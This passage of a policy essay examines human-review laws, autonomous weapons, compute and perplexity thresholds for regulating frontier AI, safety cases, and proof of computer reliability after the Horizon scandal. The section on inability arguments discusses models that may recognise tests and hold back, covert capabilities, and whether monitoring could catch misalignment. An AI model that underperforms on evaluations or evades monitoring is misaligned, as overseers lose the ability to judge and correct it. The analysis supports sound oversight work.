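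A German study of about 463,000 women, published in 2025, used AI partly to check radiologists' readings. When a radiologist read a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, it prompted her to look again. These prompts led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Because the radiologist gives her judgment first, she can't simply follow the software's answer. The order of work matters as much as whether a person is present, but human-review laws rarely mention it.

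A reviewer's skill can also decline if a machine does most of the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations. When they worked without it afterwards, they found one in 22 percent. The study was observational, and a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of errors in the first year may correct fewer in the fifth, and an agency that tested her only at the start would not notice.

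### What the critics propose

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do damage, because an official who could have rejected a bad algorithm can defend it by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a system she had little power to correct. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

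Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then approve or reject the plan. This would make a vague duty testable. In the benefits example, the agency would have to measure how many errors its officials correct and how many they add, so it would learn when the reviewer stopped helping.

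The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers make a different mistake. Lawmakers assume that putting people and machines together will combine their strengths, when it may combine their weaknesses. The professors want legislators to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole arrangement, including her training, her workload and the time she has. Besides correcting errors, the possible jobs they list include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, keeping it going when the machine fails, and preserving somebody's employment.

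This is more useful for old laws than Green's test of accuracy, because a reviewer who adds errors might still be serving one of the other purposes. But it also makes a bad requirement easy to defend, since once evidence shows that reviewers lower accuracy, an agency can always claim that the reviewers were there to protect dignity. Lawmakers can make that harder by stating the purpose in advance.

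### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accountability is the reason officials and legislators most often give for human review. People want someone to answer for a decision, and a machine can't lose its job or go to prison. But whoever answers for a decision need not have checked it, as with California's notices to the makers of driverless cars. Having a junior employee review the machine's decisions may reduce accountability if she takes the blame and the managers who bought the system escape it.

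A person affected by a decision may also have a right to be heard. Hearings correct mistakes, but people also value the chance to explain themselves to someone who can change the result. An accurate machine would weaken the first reason for hearings but not the second. Machines can also process an applicant's arguments, and they have more time than officials do, but it is unclear whether applicants would accept that as a hearing. Some would prefer it to a form letter from an overworked clerk. Where the law leaves room for mercy, "more accurate" may not mean much, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare the machine's decisions with.

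Of the reasons for human review, dignity is the hardest to measure. The German privacy lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes Article 22 as protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision. This idea has more force when the decision is a judgment of the person, such as a prison sentence, than when it is a calculation, such as a tax refund. Few people would feel insulted if a machine worked out their refund. Human review also doesn't protect dignity when the reviewer spends only 1.2 seconds on a file.

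The remaining reason is that when everyone uses the same machine, its errors fall on the same people. Suppose that loan officers at each of five banks wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five banks reject the same good applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five switch to one scoring system that wrongly rejects only 2 percent, each bank wrongly rejects far fewer people, but one good applicant in 50 is now rejected by all five. Real loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes were never fully independent, but concentrating errors is still a drawback of using the same system everywhere.

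Human review is a poor remedy for errors that banks share because they use the same system, since reviewers who follow the machine repeat its mistakes. The banks could instead use different systems, or a regulator could have people decide a random sample of applications without seeing the machine's score. Uniformity is harmful only if the machine makes errors, at least where the law supplies a right answer.

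### The same laws with an error-free machine

Article 14 would lose most of its purpose if machines made no errors, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks. Those include risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a court could find some concern for dignity in the article. It should still work fairly well as machines improve, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Once a system has proved reliable, regulators could accept monitoring of its overall results instead of a check on each one. The requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match is less adaptable, because the law would need amending before one person, or none, could do the job. Still, its main effect is to stop the police or others from acting on a false match, which is the more important error to prevent.

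Article 22 would survive, because the right to contest a decision and the objection to being judged by a machine do not depend on how often the machine is wrong. But it would no longer justify having a person review every file by default. If the remaining aims are dignity and a hearing, an organisation could meet them by providing a person to those who ask for one. Few people ask, however. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) gives figures from Josh Becker, the senator behind SB 1120: American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and patients appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of them. Some of the patients who did not appeal surely had good cases. That is a strong argument for automatic review when the machine is error-prone, but the small number of appeals matters much less when it is accurate, provided that asking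 for a person is easy.

The text of SB 1120 gives mixed evidence of its purpose. A perfect machine would eliminate the wrongful denials that prompted the law. But the same section of California's code forbids an unqualified employee to deny care for lack of medical necessity, and requires the plan to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. So the legislature wanted a qualified person to answer for a refusal, whoever or whatever proposed it. Accuracy also doesn't remove the plan's conflict of interest, because the plan saves money when it refuses care and it chooses the software. A doctor on the plan's payroll is a weak protection against that, and an outside reviewer who sees a sample of the denials would be a better one.

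Illinois gave two reasons for its law. The first, stated in the act, was to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI systems. That concern would not apply to a machine that was demonstrably good at therapy, but the act gives such a machine no way to qualify, because only an individual can be a licensed professional. There is already some evidence that these systems can help. In a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults, users with depression improved considerably more than people on a waiting list, though staff monitored the conversations. The second reason, reported by Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025), was to protect the jobs of the state's therapists. Better machines strengthen that reason, but protecting those jobs harms residents who can't afford a therapist.

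The American exemption for clinical software leaves it lightly regulated because a doctor can check its reasoning, but that assumption becomes doubtful well before the software is perfect. If a program is right 99 times in 100 and always gives plausible reasons, a doctor who reads them will usually agree, even when the program is wrong. She has then done the review the exemption depends on, but it hasn't protected the patient. To qualify, the developer also has to design the program so that doctors won't rely primarily on it, even if relying on it would be better for patients. Evidence from patients treated with the software would be a better basis for light regulation than a doctor's ability to follow its reasoning.

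### Autonomous weapons

Lawmakers and companies disagree about whether a person should make the decision to kill, and their reasons divide in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement.

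One of Anthropic's two refusals concerned fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Amodei did not object to them in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" and the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. He also offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic would have no reason left to maintain this refusal if the technology and the safeguards became good enough. The other refusal concerned mass surveillance of Americans, which, like the cheap tracking in *Carpenter*, becomes more dangerous as the technology improves. Amodei warned that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life.

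The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. It also requires rigorous testing and, for many systems, review by senior officials. "Appropriate" is a standard, like reasonable care, so as weapons become more reliable the department can demand less direct control without amending the directive. Critics see that as the directive's main defect. The United States has accepted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them, and they did not make this depend on how well AI performs.

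Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued for a permanent rule in a 2013 report. He wrote that a machine, which can't die and has no morality, should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, using a weapon that never hit a civilian by mistake would still wrong the soldiers it killed, because no one had considered whether to spare them. The main reply is that a dead soldier's family may care little who or what made the decision, and that refusing a more accurate weapon could lead to more civilian deaths. Someone who holds Heyns's view has to accept those deaths, at least in principle.

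In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and for a separate ban on those that target human beings. Engineers could one day make the first ban unnecessary by building predictable weapons. The second rests mainly on ethical objections to letting a machine decide to kill a person, which better engineering would not remove.

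## How do rules for the most powerful AI models go out of date?

Human-review laws apply when someone uses a machine for a particular job, such as deciding a claim or refusing a treatment. Since 2023, governments have also regulated the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. They had to define those models in advance, often before anyone could test them, and most did so by counting the operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) used in training.

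### Why lawmakers count operations

Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and knows roughly how many operations it will take, so a law with a computation threshold can apply before the model exists. An official can check the count without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

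President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller biological model might help someone make a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses 10^26 and counts the operations used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. By August 2026, three states had such laws, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

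In Europe, the developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

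Supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, wanted to cover the generation of models that would follow GPT-4, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough way to describe it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that nobody had found that danger begins at that figure. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but argue that this one is getting worse. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy.

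### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose that better model designs, data and training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor *a* each year. After *t* years, a model trained with exactly the threshold amount *T* can do what once needed

T × a^t operations.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *a* about 2.8. Their margin of error for the halving time runs from five to fourteen months, so *a* could be between 1.8 and 5.3. The table applies these values to the EU's 10^25 threshold.

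| Years since the threshold was set | a = 1.8 | a = 2.8 | a = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

EU negotiators settled on the threshold in 2023. On the middle estimate, a developer who stays just under it in late 2026 gets a model that would have needed more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2023, over twice the amount that triggered the American reporting duty.

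The estimate is old, and *a* may have risen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates software progress by comparing the capabilities of leading models with the computation used to train them and attributing part of the improvement to better methods. There is also a sign of recent acceleration at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, calculate that OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may account for part of that acceleration, so it doesn't supply a new value for *a*. The much faster fall in the price of an answer doesn't supply one either, because it also reflects cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running a finished model.

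### Should the threshold go up or down?

If the law is meant to catch every model that can do a certain kind of harm, the threshold has to fall as developers need less computation to build one. After three years of progress at the middle rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23.

The EU treats models that can generate language, images or video and were trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose models, with lighter duties than the most powerful models have. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be. A threshold of 4 × 10^23 would probably cover a large share of these models, including many from companies that couldn't afford the safety work.

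If a law is meant for the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet knows, its threshold has to rise with the size of the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years to stay in the same place relative to the leaders. A law meant to cover every model that can do what the leaders could do in 2023 would need a threshold more than a thousand times lower than that, because efficient models can now match those leaders with less computation. A threshold left at 10^25 suits neither aim, since it misses these efficient models and includes others that are now far behind the leaders.

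The EU's definition favors the second aim. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that met it in 2023 may not meet it today, even though it can do as much harm as before.

Lawmakers knew the compute threshold would go out of date. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, without a new statute. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms arguably justify lowering the threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, while better hardware arguably justifies raising it, because ordinary models start to exceed it.

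The Commission had not used this power by September 2026, and the Act's threshold was still 10^25. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable.

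The Act is somewhat flexible even without an amendment. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Both require the Commission to judge models one by one, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

Outsiders can't say exactly how many models exceed either figure, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use to train their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its o1 and o3 models had crossed 10^26.

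### Capability that the count misses

Those two models belong to a type that undermines the threshold in another way. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when given more time, and the extra computation is not part of training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

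Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. SB 53 counts the computation used in that stage, but in 2025 industry observers put post-training at only 10 to 20 percent of the total, so a large gain in ability might add little to the count.

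Legislators could also count the computation used to run a model, but then a weak chatbot with enough users would exceed any threshold. They could instead count the most computation a model may spend on one answer, but users can run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computation to train.

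Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also make computation thresholds outdated. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model stays under both the European and the American thresholds but has much of the larger one's skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a statute would have to settle whether the computation used to generate those answers counts toward the smaller model's total, how to count a failed run that engineers restart, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so cover different models.

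New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor's later agreement with legislators rewrote much of the bill. A rule covering distilled models works if the regulator can find out where the training data came from, which is difficult when a developer has collected the outputs of another company's model without permission.

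### Arguments from inability

Developers also rely on AI's limits when they argue that a model is safe to release. In an inability argument, the developer names a harm, works out what someone would have to do to cause it, and tests whether the model can do those things or help someone do them. If the model fails at tasks easier than the real ones, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without. If the two groups do equally well, the model adds little to the danger.

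*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside safeguards would stop it (control), it would not try (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability and to need the other arguments as systems became more powerful.

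The argument depends on the quality of the tests. Testers may not know the best way to get a model to do a task, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Tests can also become too easy to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

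Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers that model and makes an inability argument, among others. On misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, it first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and may change suddenly as models get bigger.

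METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they gave limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

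The part of the safety case that METR trusted most will fail as models improve. When it does, the developer must show that the model wouldn't try to cause the harm, or that monitoring, restricted access and other controls would stop it. For misuse by people, the developer must show that its safeguards withstand determined users. This evidence takes time to collect, and the developer needs it before the model gains the capability, because the old argument no longer works after that.

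It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misaligned autonomous actions also rose slightly, from "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025) to "low" in August 2026.

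### Testing for danger directly

Since regulators care about what a model can do, they could make the law apply when a test shows that a model has dangerous abilities. Such a test would capture gains that a count of training operations misses, including those from distillation and reasoning at run time, and it wouldn't need updating when training gets cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts don't agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. Some of these properties would appear during training, when they are hardest to see. Worse, if finding a danger would bring a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look, as the hospital did in the capnograph case. The objection is weaker if an outside body runs the tests, but METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 suggests that even a specialist can run short of hard enough tasks.

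A government can also decide case by case which models can be released. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevented releases of frontier models in 2026 using unspecified criteria. Unstated criteria can't go out of date, but developers can't plan for them and nobody can check whether officials apply them consistently.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies instead of models. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would cover everything risky the company does.

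They compare AI with banking. American regulators approve drugs one by one, since a drug changes little once it is on sale. They largely regulate banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company also changes its models constantly, and some of the dangers it poses don't come from the properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that guard against accidents. A company might also use a powerful model internally and never release it.

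The trigger should go out of date more slowly, because the list of companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research changes less than the list of leading models. It also avoids the disputes about counting, although accountants would disagree about what belongs in a research budget. Legislators without technical training can understand it.

Spending is still only a proxy, though, and a spending trigger can also go out of date. If a certain dangerous model costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, it will cost about $45 million in three years, even without savings from cheaper chips. A company could then build it without coming near the trigger. Regulating large companies is therefore a good way to learn about new dangers early, which is the proposal's main aim, but it does little to control dangerous models once they become cheap to build.

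California's SB 53 identifies models by computation but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state agency must review the definitions every year. Revenue is a weaker test than research spending in one respect, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

### A limit on text prediction

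OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different yardstick. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Suppose it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its loss is the average of their negative logarithms,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

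and its perplexity is e^L. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half in half of the cases and one eighth in the rest, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from better predictors. He published OpenAI's figures to start a common scale, even though they show competitors where the company stands. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone.

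A limit based on perplexity fixes the main fault in counting operations. If a better method produces the same predictor with a third of the computation, its perplexity doesn't change and the limit still applies. Pachocki himself named several weaknesses, including that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity ignores progress after pretraining. The second is serious. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made with its reasoning models.

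Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss would be a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that such a limit would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that developers could keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit was lifted.

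*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could game such a limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but in other cases it could be hard to tell gaming from an unusual design. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favor the proposal as a start on a standard that developers could extend, and they would add limits on the discovery of better training methods.

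A perplexity limit would also go out of date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose developers publish the trained weights. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a capability index rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among all the models studied, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading laboratories, two years under a fixed limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, since laboratories that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

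Anthropic has proposed other measures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The oversight measure comes closer than operations or perplexity to measuring whether people can still control the systems. Only Anthropic has the data, so it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to check the figures.

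## How much evidence shows that a limit has gone?

Anyone who wants to drop a safeguard because machines have improved has to decide how much proof of improvement is enough. In 1999 the British Parliament dropped such a safeguard based on little more than general confidence in computers. Courts later relied on records from a faulty accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices.

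### Section 69

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor in England and Wales could use a document produced by a computer only with proof that the computer was operating properly and that nobody had used it improperly. Slight proof could be enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills at a Marks & Spencer shop were working, because she was familiar with how they operated.

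The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming English law, recommended repeal in 1997. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from someone entering wrong data. It expected the ordinary law of evidence to "work fairly" instead, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament agreed. According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If there is such evidence, the party relying on the record has to prove that the computer worked.

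The commission had no failure rates to support its view of computer errors, and it may have misread its experts. Christie reports in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* that two of the three main experts the commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft. More than 900 people were convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions.

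To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs and the engineers who understood them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of this data before her trial in 2010. The judge let the trial go ahead without it, and she went to prison while pregnant.

However, the presumption's part in these convictions is easy to overstate. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the campaigning website Post Office Scandal, notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. At Misra's trial a Fujitsu engineer testified in support of Horizon, so the prosecution might well have satisfied section 69 had it still applied. The Post Office's failure to disclose known faults would have done damage under either rule. Elkington argues that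 the repeal still made the convictions possible, and it did remove the only requirement that prosecutors address whether the system worked.

Even a system that is right almost all the time can be poor evidence of theft. In a hypothetical year, 10,000 branches use Horizon. Thefts cause a shortfall at 20 of them, and a software fault creates a false shortfall at 10 others. Horizon is correct for 99.9 percent of branches. But the Post Office investigates only the 30 that show a shortfall, and a third of those subpostmasters are innocent. A presumption that computers are generally reliable doesn't help a court that sees only the records that led to a prosecution.

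The Post Office also had a distorted record of Horizon's reliability. It counted false shortfalls as thefts, so every conviction made the system look more accurate.

In 2019, in a lawsuit brought by 555 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021. The appeals were slow, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act on 24 May 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a court examining each case.

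### The presumption since 2025

Ministers were slower to reconsider the presumption. In May 2022 the government had "no plans to review" it because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry wanted an approach that would still work after further changes in technology, including AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

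In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also said the minister had found that France, Germany and India demand more proof than England does, and he remarked that their criminal courts still function.

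The committee that writes those rules approved draft changes on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. It had considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay, where such changes would naturally go. The presumption was still in place more than two years after Parliament quashed the convictions.

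The committee's worry is reasonable. Most prosecutions now involve a phone record, a breath test or a camera, and a defendant who did not really doubt that evidence could delay the trial by demanding proof. Baroness Kidron answered, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that evidence so pervasive cannot be allowed to "remain above the law". The withdrawn amendment partly addressed both points, since it required proof only where someone had a reasonable challenge.

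US federal rule-makers are also hesitating. A proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test that applies to expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now and planned further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). But Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

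### What a clean record proves

Suppose a court or regulator does ask for proof, and the developer replies that the system has run *n* times without a failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

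p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 runs without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000. A system that failed more often would complete 1,000 runs without a failure less than one time in twenty.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would need

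3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This test is hard to pass, even for a safe car. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be expected to have three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would pass less than a quarter of the time. Failing therefore doesn't show that a car is dangerous. The developer can keep driving, but each death raises the total mileage required, to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two.

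Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Its record on injuries is much stronger evidence, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a regulator who relies on that record must assume that cars that avoid ordinary injuries also avoid deaths, and injuries and deaths may have different causes.

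### Not appreciably worse

A regulator thinking of dropping a safeguard doesn't usually need to show that results will improve. If the safeguard is expensive, showing that they won't get much worse may be enough. Medical researchers test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they set a margin, the largest worsening they would accept in return for the new method's advantages. The new method passes if the worst result still reasonably consistent with the data falls inside the margin. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, the margin was a 20 percent increase in interval cancers, and the new method passed because the data made an increase that large unlikely.

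Without a margin, a small trial can mislead. Suppose an agency tries a machine on 500 claims and its officials on another 500, and finds 10 errors in each group. The agency could report no significant difference, but the machine's true error rate could still be about 1.7 percentage points above the officials' 2 percent, or nearly double. To have a good chance of ruling out an increase of more than half a point, the agency would need about 12,000 claims in each group. Halving that margin would take about four times as many.

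Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. If the agency decides a million claims a year, half a percentage point is 5,000 people, and the taxpayers who benefit from the saving are mostly not the people the machine wrongly refuses. Agencies should therefore publish the margin and the reason for it before they see the results.

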